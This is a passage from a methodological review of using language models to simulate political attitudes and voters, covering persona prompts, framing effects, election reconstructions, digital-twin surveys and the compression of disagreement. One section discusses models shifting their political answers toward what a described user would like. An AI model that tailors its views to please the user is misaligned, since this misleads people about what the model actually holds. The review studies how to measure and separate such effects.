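This suggests that personas share an internal signal for "preferred by the current character", although each probe remained somewhat biased toward the persona it was trained on. The researchers looked for a fixed set of preferences underneath all the personas and found no clear sign of one. If the same holds for policies, which they did not test, then a model's default political position belongs to one more character, the assistant, and a persona prompt replaces that position rather than hiding it.

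### Moral values instead of identities

A label such as "right-authoritarian" names the answer the evaluator expects. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) assigned moral values instead of political labels. They gave 12 models a completed moral questionnaire whose answers either endorsed or rejected one value, described the answers as the model's own, and then administered the Political Compass Test. In another version, they asked the model to act as a political strategist and choose the answers most likely to appeal to a voter with those values.

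The shifts below are the position after endorsing a value minus the position after rejecting it, averaged over the models:

| Value | As the model's own: economic, social | As a strategist: economic, social |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.8, −3.7 | −7.4, −5.3 |
| Fairness | −6.5, −3.9 | −8.4, −5.6 |
| Loyalty | +1.8, +5.4 | +1.9, +8.3 |
| Authority | +2.9, +6.8 | +3.6, +9.3 |
| Purity | +0.6, +4.8 | +1.2, +7.1 |
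| Utilitarianism | +2.4, +2.0 | +3.5, +4.6 |
| Deontology | −1.5, −0.7 | −1.5, −1.7 |

These figures measure the gap between two opposite conditions, not the distance of either from the default. The same gap between Qwen2.5 72B's two political labels is 7.3 points on the economic axis and 9.2 on the social axis, so a moral value can move a model about as far as an explicit political label can.

Moral values also separate the economic and social axes better than political labels do. Care and fairness mainly affect economic positions, while loyalty, authority and purity mainly affect social ones. An evaluator can learn more about why a conservative persona answers as it does from these separate effects than from a single rightward shift.

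But some of the effect is circular. The moral questionnaire's section on authority includes a statement that all children need to learn respect for authority, and the political test includes one that discipline is the most important thing for children to learn. A model that has just endorsed the first will naturally agree with the second. Utilitarianism avoids most of this overlap, because the researchers conveyed it through historical dilemmas chosen to have little to do with particular political topics. It shifted the models less, but almost all of them moved right on economics.

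Yuan and colleagues also recruited 100 people and compared 30 who mostly gave utilitarian answers with 30 who mostly didn't. The utilitarian group was 0.8 points further right and 1.9 points more authoritarian. The models moved in the same directions, but three times as far on economics. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between people and models, because the people only leaned toward a value, whereas the models had to endorse or reject it throughout.

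The strategist version increased nearly every shift. For authority, the social shift rose from 6.8 points to 9.3. When the model predicted how another person would answer, the shift was 7.5. Two evaluators could give a model the same moral profile and report quite different shifts because one asked for the model's opinion and the other asked for a strategist's pitch.

### Movement without a persona

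Models also shift position when nobody assigns them a persona. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about ten contested topics, with questions set in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They scored answers on a five-point scale, with higher numbers meaning more support for one designated side, in practice the more liberal one. The neutral versions of the questions came from national election surveys.

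Loaded terms consistently affected the models' answers. The researchers wrote pairs of questions that differed only in vocabulary, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". On average, the two versions produced answers 0.74 points apart. Among the seven open-weight models, the change of words reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs. Among the three closed models, it did so in 4.2%, and almost all of those reversals came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which reversed on 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed on at most 0.9%.

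Premises built into the question had a larger effect, 1.14 points on average, but the multiple-choice half of this figure may overstate the effect. A model that answers "agree", a 4, to any reasonable statement would agree both that immigration strains public services and that it helps the economy grow. The scoring reverses the first answer to a 2, so the model appears to have moved 2 points, although the two opinions are compatible. Free-text answers don't have this problem, and for eight of the ten models the effect was larger there. However, a free-text reply that only discusses the premise may look like support for it.

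The third treatment kept the question fixed and added a biography of the user. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues combined political ideology, race, gender, age and education into 2,700 profiles. Only ideology changed the models' answers much. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 points for Qwen 3.6 27B, which is 37% of the width of the scale. The gap between Qwen2.5 72B's two labeled personas was also 37% of the economic scale. The comparison is rough because the questions and models differ, but it shows that a model can adjust as much to its user as to a role.

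The researchers left out Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite because it gave usable answers to only 59% of the prompts with biographies and failed more often when the user was conservative. Averaging its remaining answers would have mixed changes in its position with changes in its willingness to answer.

### Telling role-play from agreement with the user

Telling a model to "answer as a conservative" can shift its answers to the right for two reasons, and the shift looks the same either way. The model may play the part, or it may take the instruction as a sign that the person asking is conservative and give answers that person would like.

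An evaluator can separate them by varying the persona and the user independently. These invented figures show how often a model picks the more conservative of two policies:

| | Liberal user | User not described | Conservative user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Conservative persona | 70% | 80% | 90% |

The persona adds 55 to 60 points whether the user is liberal or conservative, and replacing a liberal user with a conservative one adds 20 to 25 points with or without the persona. The model is both playing the role and adjusting to the user, and the role has the larger effect. If the persona had worked only as a clue about the user, describing the user as a liberal would have removed most of its effect, and the lower left cell would be near 10%. The table fits Fu and colleagues' experiment, in which personas changed where models started but had little influence on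 how far a user then moved them.

The middle column is the least informative because, as Törnberg and Schimmel found, models tend to treat an undescribed user as a researcher who wants a Democratic-leaning answer. Describing a user on each political side and averaging the two results is safer.

Another check is to ask the model how a conservative would answer, without asking it to be one. A prediction about someone else is less likely to be skewed by a tendency to please the user. If the predictions match the answers given in character, the model is probably using its picture of conservatives for both. If the predictions are strongly conservative but the in-character answers are mild, the model's default position or its idea of the user may be making the in-character answers milder.

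### Reporting a shift

With a default position d and a position p under the persona, the shift is s = p − d. On a map with two axes this is an arrow, and its length alone can mislead. Under the left-libertarian label, Qwen2.5 7B moved 2.83 points right and 0.40 toward liberty, an arrow 2.86 points long. To see how much of it went the intended way, choose an arrow u of length 1 that points in the expected direction, here (−0.71, −0.71), and compute

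s · u = 2.83 × (−0.71) + (−0.40) × (−0.71) ≈ −1.7.

The model moved a long way and ended 1.7 points further from its target direction than it began. For Qwen2.5 72B, the same calculation gives +2.9 for a movement of length 2.9, so nearly all of its movement was in the target direction. The evaluator should choose the target direction, u, before seeing the results.

When Bernardelle and colleagues reworded their prompts without changing the personas, Mistral 7B's average social score moved by 1.51 points. The left-libertarian label moved it by only 1.25 points, so that label's effect on Mistral is hard to distinguish from the effect of wording. For Qwen2.5 72B, the right-authoritarian label's effect is clearly distinguishable, because it moved the social score by 6.88 points and rewording moved it by 0.31.

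Paraphrases are a good test of wording only if they differ enough. Sakhawat and colleagues found that wording explained less than 2% of the variation in scores, but their ten versions differed in a single line, such as "What is your view on the following proposition". The percentage also depends on how far apart the models' scores are. Their comparison included Grok 4.1 Fast at +3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at −6.3, so almost any effect of wording would look small as a share of the variation.

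A better design runs the default and the persona under each paraphrase and subtracts the default score from the persona score for that paraphrase. Suppose a model's default economic scores under three wordings are −3.0, −2.4 and −3.6, and its scores as a conservative are +2.0, +2.5 and +1.3. The default varies by more than a point, but the shifts are 5.0, 4.9 and 4.9, so the wording hardly affects how far the persona moves the model. An evaluator who compared one default run with one persona run under a different wording could have reported a shift as small as 3.7 or as large as 6.1.

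Evaluators should report shifts in both scale points and standard deviations. Qwen2.5 7B moved 2.83 points, or 3.9 standard deviations, while Llama 3.1 8B moved 4.52 points under the other label but only 3.0 standard deviations, because its personas were more spread out to begin with. For utilities fitted to policy choices, the evaluator can place the default and persona utilities on axes computed from fixed reference points. The evaluator can also report the correlation between the two sets, since a persona can reorder many policies without moving the model along the main axis.

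## Whether simulated groups match the averages and votes of real ones

A persona that moves a language model five points to the right may move it too far or not far enough to match the real group. Most comparisons with that group begin with aggregate figures, such as its average answer, the share of people who pick each option, or each party's share of the vote.

### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure is the difference in means. Researchers number the answers along the scale, average them in each group and subtract one average from the other. Suppose half of a real group answers 1 on a five-point scale and the other half answers 5, while every simulated member answers 3. Both averages are 3, so the difference is zero, even though no simulated answer matches a real one.

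The *total variation distance* detects this problem:

TVD = ½ Σₖ |p̂ₖ − pₖ|

Here p̂ₖ is the share of simulated people who choose option k, and pₖ is the share of real people who do. The result is the proportion of simulated answers that would have to change for the two groups to match, which is 100% in this example. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, total variation ignores how many steps apart answers are on the scale. Parties on a ballot have no such order, so total variation suits votes well. For unordered answers, Yang uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, which depends on how far each distribution is from the average of the two.

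Election studies often report the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the parties' simulated and real vote shares. This average can look small when there are many parties. With nine parties, an average error of 2.5 points adds up to 22.5 points. That total counts each misplaced vote twice, once for the party that gains it and once for the party that loses it, so the simulation gives about 11% of the votes to the wrong party.

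Even an exact total can come from poor predictions. In this invented example, a model predicts whether each of 100 Republican voters supports a tariff:

| Voters | Real supporters | Simulated supporters | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 older | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| 50 younger | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| All 100 | 60 | 60 | 50 |

The model labels 25 older supporters as opponents and 25 younger opponents as supporters. The total is still right, but half the predictions are wrong and the gap between the generations is reversed. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a study of simulated consumer panels, warns that a matching total can hide this kind of reversal. Someone who knew only that 60% support the tariff, and assigned answers at random in that proportion, would make about 48 mistakes, compared with the model's 50.

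### Reconstructing a Czech election

Neruda and colleagues tried to reproduce the 2021 Czech parliamentary election from a survey of 3,880 people, designed to represent the adult population. Their profiles contain ten traits, of which eight are facts such as age, education, income and region, and two are attitudes (how people rate their own living standard and how interested they are in politics). The researchers left out party, ideology and opinions on issues such as NATO.

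They gave the profiles to four OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of each. For every profile, a model returned the probability that the person voted and a probability for each of nine choices (eight named parties or coalitions and "other"). A respondent i then contributes

wᵢₚ = P(p | i) × P(voted | i)

votes to party p. Someone with an 80% chance of voting and, if they vote, a 50% chance of choosing the populist party ANO adds 0.4 votes to ANO's total. Dividing each party's total by the sum for all parties gives its predicted share.

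The best models missed the official vote shares by about 2.5 points on average, similar to the error of the last polls before the election. Errors were fairly even across regions, and slightly higher where turnout was volatile. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, had trouble predicting turnout and gave 61% of respondents no chance of voting, so its result depends on a minority of the sample.

The predictions also reproduced the country's political blocs. In GPT-4o's output, support for the Pirates and Mayors alliance rose with support for the Spolu coalition (correlation 0.76) and fell as support for ANO rose (−0.81). The shares must add up to 100%, so some negative correlation is automatic, but the pattern also fits a separate panel study of how voters moved between parties.

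Totals can be this accurate even when individual predictions are poor, because random errors partly cancel. If the predicted probability for one party is off by a random 20 points in each profile, the average over 3,880 profiles is typically off by 0.3 points. Averaging does not remove a political bias in the model, so if every prediction is shifted 5 points toward the same party, the average is also off by 5 points.

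Elections are also an easy subject, as Neruda and colleagues acknowledge. Thousands of articles explain which kinds of Czechs vote for which parties, and the models were presumably trained on many of them. Earlier research cited in the paper found that political cynicism identifies ANO's supporters better than age or income does, so ANO should be harder to predict than parties with a distinct social base. Polls were the main outside benchmark. A regression fitted to the same ten traits would have been a harder one, because it would show whether the language models add anything to ordinary survey statistics.

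### Could the models simply remember the result?

The models' training data run to October 2023 or June 2024, well after the election. When Neruda and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for the result, its average error was 0.5 points. At the national level, this was more accurate than simulating thousands of voters.

This makes the national match weak evidence that the models can infer how Czechs vote from their profiles. A model that had memorized the result could ignore every profile, return the national shares 3,880 times, and match the election perfectly. The models' answers did vary with the profiles, especially with education and age, so memorizing the national result can't explain everything. But the training data could also have included published analyses of how each social group voted. Neruda and colleagues say that the models recovered the political blocs without access to electoral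 statistics. The prompts didn't include those statistics, but the training data did. They present the method as a way to study what a model has learned about society and don't claim it can forecast elections.

A cleaner test uses events that happened after the model's training data ends. The simulation of the European Parliament described earlier passed such a test, but its personas included each member's party, and its prompts included speeches from the debate. Neruda and colleagues cite a study of the 2024 European elections in which simulations using only demographic profiles performed poorly, and unevenly across countries and languages.

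The polling organization Pew Research Center has run a more recent test with "digital twins". Each twin is a language model that answers as one real member of Pew's survey panel, based on that person's demographic profile and earlier answers. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) compares the twins with the panel on approval of President Trump:

| | January 2026, real | January 2026, twins | April 2026, real | April 2026, twins |
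|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 46% | 34% | 46% |
| Democrats and leaners | 6% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Republicans and leaners | 72% | 88% | 69% | 88% |

The twins' answers did not reflect the fall in approval since early 2025, when the real figure was 47%. Outdated knowledge would explain much of this, but not all. Even at the start of the term, only 84% of real Republicans approved, and approval among the Republican twins was higher than among Republicans in any of Pew's surveys of the term. The model may also be exaggerating what the word "Republican" implies.

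### Policy choices in Brazil

In the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studies software agents that could express a citizen's views on many separate policies, so that the citizen isn't limited to choosing between parties. The relevant chapter is based on a 2024 article and uses models from that period.

During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies. The 67 policies came from the programs of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva on the left and Jair Bolsonaro on the right. Gudiño-Rosero fine-tuned six language models on some volunteers' choices, political orientation, age, sex, education and location, then had the models predict other volunteers' choices. Fine-tuning was necessary because the untuned models always picked the first option.

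The main baseline was a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing people always choose Lula's policies and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons across six models, two kinds of voter and two programs. They also correctly predicted 65–77% of choices between two policies from the same program, where the rule makes no prediction.

For the group as a whole, Gudiño-Rosero calculated each policy's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won:

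Wᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ / Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the number of times people chose policy i over policy j. A random 5% of the 267 volunteers, about 13 people, recovered the full group's win rates with an R² of roughly 30%. Adding a model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining volunteers raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, adding predictions raised R² by only 7 to 10 percentage points.

The improvement is large for small samples, but R² can be high when the predicted win rates follow the right pattern but are the wrong size. If the real win rates of three policies are 80%, 50% and 20%, predictions of 60%, 50% and 40% give an R² of 100%. A harder baseline than the bundle rule would be to always choose whichever policy won more often in the sample, no matter who is answering. Changing the personal details in the prompts made little difference to the aggregate result, so much of the gain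 may come from knowing which policies are popular with everyone. That knowledge is useful for estimating totals, but it isn't evidence that a model can represent different kinds of citizens. The results also apply only to the volunteers, who weren't a representative sample of Brazilians.

### Why a stated party makes the test easy

The Czech profiles never mention a party, while the ones Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 included both party and ideology. This difference matters because party alone can predict most votes. Suppose a sample is 45% Democrats, 45% Republicans and 10% independents, and 95% of partisans vote for their own party. A rule that predicts that partisans vote for their stated party and guesses at random for independents gets 90.5% of votes right, and the overall result about right. A language model that does equally well may be relying only on the stated party.

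A model given only a person's age, sex, income and region has to relate these traits to voting. But it can still treat them as labels for a typical group member and make little use of any other information it has about the person. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) tested for this in *Necessary for What?*. They gave 11 open-weight models eight of a person's earlier survey answers and a 15-item demographic profile, which belonged to that person in one condition and to someone else chosen at random in another.

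The researchers used a Pew survey about economic inequality and an international survey about national identity, both with American respondents. They swapped the profiles in the prompts but kept each respondent's earlier answers, to separate the effects of the two. The differences between groups mostly followed the profiles in the prompts. They would have followed the real respondents if the models had relied on the earlier answers. In the Pew survey, the median model reproduced 36% of the real differences between groups when the researchers sorted its answers by the profile shown, but only 12% when they sorted them by the respondents' own traits.

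This is clearest for income. People with household incomes of at least $100,000 are 45 percentage points more likely to invest in shares, bonds or funds outside retirement accounts than people with household incomes of $30,000 to $50,000. When the profiles were swapped, the median model's predicted gap was 51 points when people were grouped by the income shown in their profiles, and 2 points when they were grouped by their actual income.

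Wang and colleagues point out that researchers often validate simulated respondents by checking whether the answers reproduce known group differences. A model can largely pass that check using only the group labels. The same is true when researchers tell a model that someone is a Republican and check whether its answers look Republican. A harder test is to ask about policies on which Republicans are divided and compare the model's prediction with what the label alone would suggest, as the Brazilian study did with its bundle rule.

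Whose profile a model received made little difference to how closely its answers matched population totals. Given a person's eight earlier answers but no profile, the models produced answer distributions 22 to 51 points (total variation) from the real ones. Adding the person's own profile reduced that distance by less than one point for the median model, and a stranger's profile helped about as much. A regression fitted to other people's answers came within about 2 points of the real distributions.

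### Which groups models match worst

*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans. The researchers divided respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and stated ideology. The model predicted the average opinion of moderates best. Its error grew toward both ends of the spectrum, and much more toward the conservative end. Race and gender had little effect on accuracy once the researchers accounted for differences between questions.

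In Pew's test, the twins' error averaged 12 points over nearly 300 questions, according to Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*. These are the groups that each study found easier and harder to match:

| Source | Better matched | Worse matched |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | Democrats (13.6 points of error), White adults (12.5) | Republicans (16.1), Black adults (15.1) |
| Gong and colleagues | Moderates | Conservatives |
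| Gudiño-Rosero | Left-wing and college-educated people | Conservatives, centrists and people without college education |
| Wang and colleagues | Income groups | Religious and ethnic groups |

When Gudiño-Rosero retrained the models on equal numbers from each group, all six still predicted left-wing participants better, so a shortage of conservatives in the training sample can't explain the Brazilian result.

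The errors on religion can reverse a finding. In the Pew data Wang and colleagues used, Catholics are 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing an adequate retirement income. When the prompt included religion, seven of the 11 models showed atheists as more likely than Catholics to say this. For ethnic origin in the national identity survey, almost half of the differences the models produced were in the wrong direction.

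How well models reproduce group differences depends partly on the type of question. The median model reproduced 76% of group differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of differences in attitudes. Income largely determines whether someone can afford to own shares, while religion is less closely tied to views on retirement policy. Still, the regression recovered 77% of the differences in attitudes, so the data contained the information needed to reproduce most of them.

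Studies have found errors in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues' models shrank differences between groups to about a fifth of their real size, while Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that Pew's twins tended to exaggerate them. The way the answers were collected may be one reason. Suppose a model gives Republicans a 60% chance of supporting a policy and Democrats 40%. Averaging the probabilities, as Wang and colleagues did, gives a gap of 20 points. If each twin instead gives its single most likely answer, the gap becomes 100 points. The models, questions and profiles also differed, so it isn't yet clear which factor matters most.

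Reward models could be one source of uneven accuracy, because developers use their scores to train language models. Yang had seven reward models score every possible answer to a set of Pew questions, converted the scores into a share for each answer, and ranked demographic groups by how closely their own answers matched those shares. The seven rankings were similar, with an average correlation of 0.67. The correlation was high for income groups (0.91) and parties (0.83) but close to zero for citizenship (0.05). People with incomes under $30,000 were among the best matched, while some religious groups and people with more extreme ideologies were among the worst.

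Yang tried three kinds of persona prompt: a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a question-and-answer pair stating the trait. The effects were small, and most models matched a group better without the prompt. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a persona prompt corrects a reward model's preferences. Yang left for later work the question of how much those preferences affect the finished language model. The ranking may also have another explanation, because a reward model that scores all answers about equally will look closest to the most divided groups, even if it shares none of their opinions.

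### When a simulated total is useful

Supporters of simulated respondents point to the low response rates of ordinary polls. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, from a polling firm with a commercial interest in the question, says that only about 0.5–2% of Americans respond to a pollster's calls and texts. Simulation is cheaper and faster, and it has done best at estimating totals.

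Asking a model to estimate a group's answers directly may work better than simulating its members. Gong and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer each question 20 times as a member of a group, then compared the results with its direct estimates of what percentage of the group would choose each answer. The direct estimates had a more accurate average in 73% of cases and a closer overall distribution in 77%. Their errors were also easier to predict. A statistical model given only the question and the group explained about half of the variation in these errors on questions it wasn't fitted to, but none of the variation in errors for the simulated individuals. Some of the accuracy could come from memorization, because the survey data were published in March 2023 and GPT-4o-mini's training data run to October of that year. Gong and colleagues think this unlikely but can't rule it out.

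If a model's errors are predictable, pollsters could combine its answers with those of real people. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes assigning more of a survey's human interviews to questions where the model's answers are less informative. The Brazilian results support a similar use, since combining a few real answers with a fine-tuned model gave better estimates than using the real answers alone.

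Critics reply that the average error is too large for the estimates to be used without such checks. An error of 12 points can turn a 56% majority into a 44% minority. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists some two dozen questions from the January survey that Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 or both estimated to within 5 points. The list includes Trump's approval, so at least one version of the twins came closer to the survey result than the 46% above. But the two models were accurate on different questions, so a pollster without human data would have struggled to tell which estimates to trust.

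*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) argues that accuracy figures mean little unless researchers also report how well a simple demographic rule does. Supporters of simulated respondents can fairly object that the regression in Wang and colleagues' study needs real answers to the question it predicts, which a pollster with a new question doesn't have. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest first testing a model on questions people have already answered, with a separate test for each estimate a survey will report.

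*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* warns that a correction based on human answers can improve the overall estimate while making estimates for demographic subgroups less accurate. That might be acceptable to a campaign that wants to know how many voters support a carbon tax, but not to one that wants to know which voters oppose it.

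## Whether simulated groups keep the disagreements among real people

Simulated citizens can show where a party is split, or which policies could win votes from both sides, only if they both match the party's average position and include realistic dissenters. Researchers call it *compression* when simulated people differ from one another much less than the real people they represent.

The closest test for policy choices is by Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*. They took pairs of proposals that real people had chosen between, and had language models choose between the same pairs in the role of those people.

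### Replaying real choices

The data come from online platforms where volunteers chose between policies, in Chile in 2019 and in France and Brazil around their 2022 presidential elections. The study used 20 choices from each of 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults. For each choice, the prompt gave the person's age, sex and position on a left-right scale (1 to 10 in Chile, 1 to 5 in the other two countries), followed by the two proposals in the original language. It also included instructions to answer A or B and not to invent other traits. For Chile, the study ran nine open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families at three temperatures each, for 27 conditions.

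*Matched agreement* is the share of choices in which a simulated person picks the same option as the corresponding real person. It ranged from 51.0% to 57.1% across the 27 conditions, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

People are inconsistent, so perhaps nobody could predict them much better. To check, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia fitted simple predictors to each Chilean's first 18 choices and tested them on the last two:

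| Predictor | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50.0% |
| Language models (12 conditions from a follow-up experiment) | 53.0–61.4% |
| Always pick the more popular proposal | 67.9% |
| Proposals plus the person's demographics | 68.7% |

The simple predictors had an advantage because they were trained on nearly 36,000 Chilean choices, while the language models were given none. But the comparison does show that Chileans' choices are not too erratic to predict.

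The popularity rule makes the same choice regardless of who is choosing, so a population that followed it would have no disagreements. That population would still match real individuals better than any of the language models did. Evaluators therefore can't use matched agreement to judge whether a simulation has preserved variety, and they need a separate measure for that.

### How far apart the simulated people are

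To measure variety, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia used a small neural network that places every person and proposal on a square and adjusts their positions until the positions predict the choices. They made one map from the real choices and another from each model's choices. They then rotated, shifted and rescaled each simulated map to bring its proposals as close as possible to the same proposals on the human map, because such maps have no fixed orientation or scale. The simulated people moved with the proposals.

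The variance among simulated people was 0.4–6.2% of the variance among real people in Chile, 2.5–4.3% in Brazil and 8.6–10.5% in France. Variance is in squared units, so at 6.2%, simulated people were typically about a quarter as far from their group's average as real people were.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. When the researchers refitted the maps from 30 random starting points, real people varied more than simulated ones in all 270 comparisons. But the average variance among simulated people rose to 14–21% of the human figure in France and 7–18% in Brazil.

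The rescaling can also exaggerate compression. On a one-dimensional map, the best rescaling factor is a regression slope. If the human and simulated positions of the proposals have the same spread but correlate at only 0.3, the slope is 0.3, and the procedure shrinks the simulated map to 30% of its size. Simulated people who were as spread out as real people before rescaling would have 9% of the human variance afterward. The Chilean maps matched poorly, with distances between proposals on the simulated maps correlating with the human distances at only 0.02 to 0.14. The very low percentages may therefore reflect both simulated people who are too alike and a simulated arrangement of policies that doesn't resemble the human one.

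The short profiles are another cause. The 1,991 Chileans had only 607 distinct combinations of age, sex and self-placement, and 87% of them shared a combination with someone else. At temperature 0, a model gives two people with the same combination the same answer for the same pair of proposals. Some of the compression would therefore occur with any model given so little information.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) also finds compression, but to a lesser degree. It does not need a map, and it gives the models more information: profiles with age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Across three American surveys, the standard deviation of simulated answers within each party was 41–91% of the human one. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in simulated answers as in real people's answers.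 Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as they are among real people.

The most extreme figures came from OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, so the problem isn't limited to open-weight or older models. But GPT-6.1-Sol answered all the questions for each simulated person in one reply, while the open models answered them separately. Having its earlier answers in context may have made GPT-6.1-Sol's later ones more likely to follow a party line.

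### What the left-right number did

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia next tested how much the self-placement number contributed. They used Gemma 4 12B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral 3 14B because each had come first on a different measure in the Chilean results. The models repeated the choices at temperature 0 with and without the number, and with the two proposals in both orders.

Swapping the order of the proposals changed 16.6–31.2% of simulated citizens' choices in Chile and 12.3–30.2% in France and Brazil, so the order effects described earlier occur here too.

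The researchers then trained a classifier to guess whether a person was on the left or the right from their demographics and position on the map. It was correct 67.4% of the time for real Chileans and 65–93% of the time for simulated Chileans whose prompts included the number. When the prompts left the number out, accuracy fell to 52–56%, no better than always guessing the larger group. The models had relied on the number rather than inferring people's politics from age and sex, and Qwen3-32B had relied on it so heavily that its simulated Chileans were much easier to classify than real ones.

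In Chile, including the number also made the models worse at predicting each person, even though the number was true of that person. Matched agreement fell by 2.6 to 3.7 percentage points in all six comparisons (three models, two orders).

The reason becomes clearer from the *political cleavage*, meaning which policies divide the left from the right, and how. The researchers fitted Bradley-Terry utilities separately for each side, then subtracted the left's utility for each proposal from the right's. A positive result means the right likes the proposal relatively more. If the differences for simulated people correlate strongly with those for real people, the same proposals divide both populations in the same way.

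The correlations were 0.49 to 0.68 in France and 0.11 to 0.41 in Brazil. In Chile they were negative for all three models, from −0.59 to −0.44, so proposals that appealed more to real Chileans on the right tended to appeal more to simulated Chileans on the left.

### Labeling the ends of the scale

The Chilean prompt gave the self-placement as a bare number, such as "8/10", and didn't say which end of the scale was the right. To see whether the models had misread it, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia added a note that 1 meant extreme left and 10 extreme right, and ran Qwen3-32B again. These are its Chilean results with the proposals in their original order:

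| Self-placement in the prompt | Left or right guessed correctly | Matched agreement | Cleavage correlation | Variance, share of human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 56% | – | 1.9% |
| Bare number | 93% | 52% | −0.44 | 6.2% |
| Number with labeled ends | 97% | 57% | +0.41 | 1.6% |

The note changed 28% of the choices in Chile, averaged over both orders of the proposals, and made the simulated groups divide in the same direction as the real ones. With the proposals swapped, the correlation rose from −0.47 to +0.39. The correlations for France and Brazil also rose in both orders. In the original order, France's went from 0.49 to 0.83 and Brazil's from 0.41 to 0.77.

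Matched agreement rose much less, by an average of 4.2 points in Chile, 3.1 in France and 3.7 in Brazil. Even these gains overstate how much the model benefited from knowing people's politics. In Chile, the labeled number produced only about one point more agreement than no number, so most of the improvement came from reversing the drop in agreement that the unlabeled number had caused.

The corrected cleavage was also too large. The typical difference in utility between left and right was about 2.7 times the human one in Chile and 1.1 to 1.6 times in France and Brazil. The variance among simulated Chileans fell to a quarter of its already low value. With the proposals in their original order, the variance rose from 10% to 28% of the human figure in France and from 3% to 19% in Brazil, but it rose by less than two percentage points in both countries when the proposals were swapped.

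The order matters more in France and Brazil because the released data for these countries always list the person's chosen proposal first. A model that tends to answer "A" will therefore seem to agree with French and Brazilian respondents in the released order and disagree with them when the order is swapped. In France, the labels raised agreement by 12 points in the released order and lowered it by 6 in the swapped order, and the Brazilian figures were similar. The labels evidently made Qwen3-32B more likely to answer "A". Averaging the two orders removes the advantage this gives, so the average gains are the ones to use.

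The researchers designed the labeling test after seeing the reversed political divide, and ran it on one model. The test showed that a missing label can reverse a simulated divide. It is unknown whether the label would also correct Gemma and Ministral, whose Chilean divides were reversed too.

### A correct dividing line between inaccurate people

A cleavage compares only the average preferences of two groups, so it can look right even if all members of a group are identical. The same is true of the map of simulated politicians.

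In this invented example, voters decide on five policies. Each real voter takes their own side's position on any given policy 70% of the time, independently of the others, while the simulated voters always take it:

| | Real voters | Simulated voters |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing voters who take the left's position on a policy | 70% | 100% |
| Right-wing voters who take the left's position | 30% | 0% |
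| Gap between the groups | 40 points | 100 points |
| Voters who side with their own camp on all five policies | 17% | 100% |

On every policy, the simulated camps differ in the same direction as the real ones. But five in six real voters disagree with their own camp on at least one issue, and none of the simulated voters do.

Matched agreement here is 70%, and a more realistic simulation would score lower. If the model drew each simulated voter's answers at random with the real probabilities, the simulation would have the right amount of dissent, but matched agreement would drop to 58% (0.7² + 0.3²), because most of the simulated dissenters would not match real ones. An evaluator who picks the simulation with the highest matched agreement may be choosing one that understates dissent. The Chilean simulations had both low agreement and little variety.

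In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) found a similar pattern in two closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. They built a profile for each of 14,000 people in the European Social Survey, which covers 28 countries, and compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with each person's own. The profiles included personal values, so they were much fuller than the Chilean ones.

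These profiles explained 19% of the variance in people's real answers, so even an ideal predictor limited to the same profile would correlate with the individual's answers at about 0.44, the square root of 0.19. The models' answers correlated with the individual's at 0.28 and 0.26. They correlated more strongly, at 0.59 and 0.55, with the typical answer of people with the same profile. Real people's answers correlate with that typical answer at 0.44, so a simulated person is more typical of the profile than the real person who supplied it.

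Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. The profile accounted for about 70% of the variance in the models' answers, and the models seemed to rely on whichever trait was closest in meaning to the question. When the researchers withheld the most influential trait, the next one took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. This would explain why group averages can look right when individuals don't. The models reproduce, and often exaggerate, the part of an opinion that follows from a person's known traits, but they leave out most of what makes two people with the same traits disagree.

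### Groups that differ in life but answer alike

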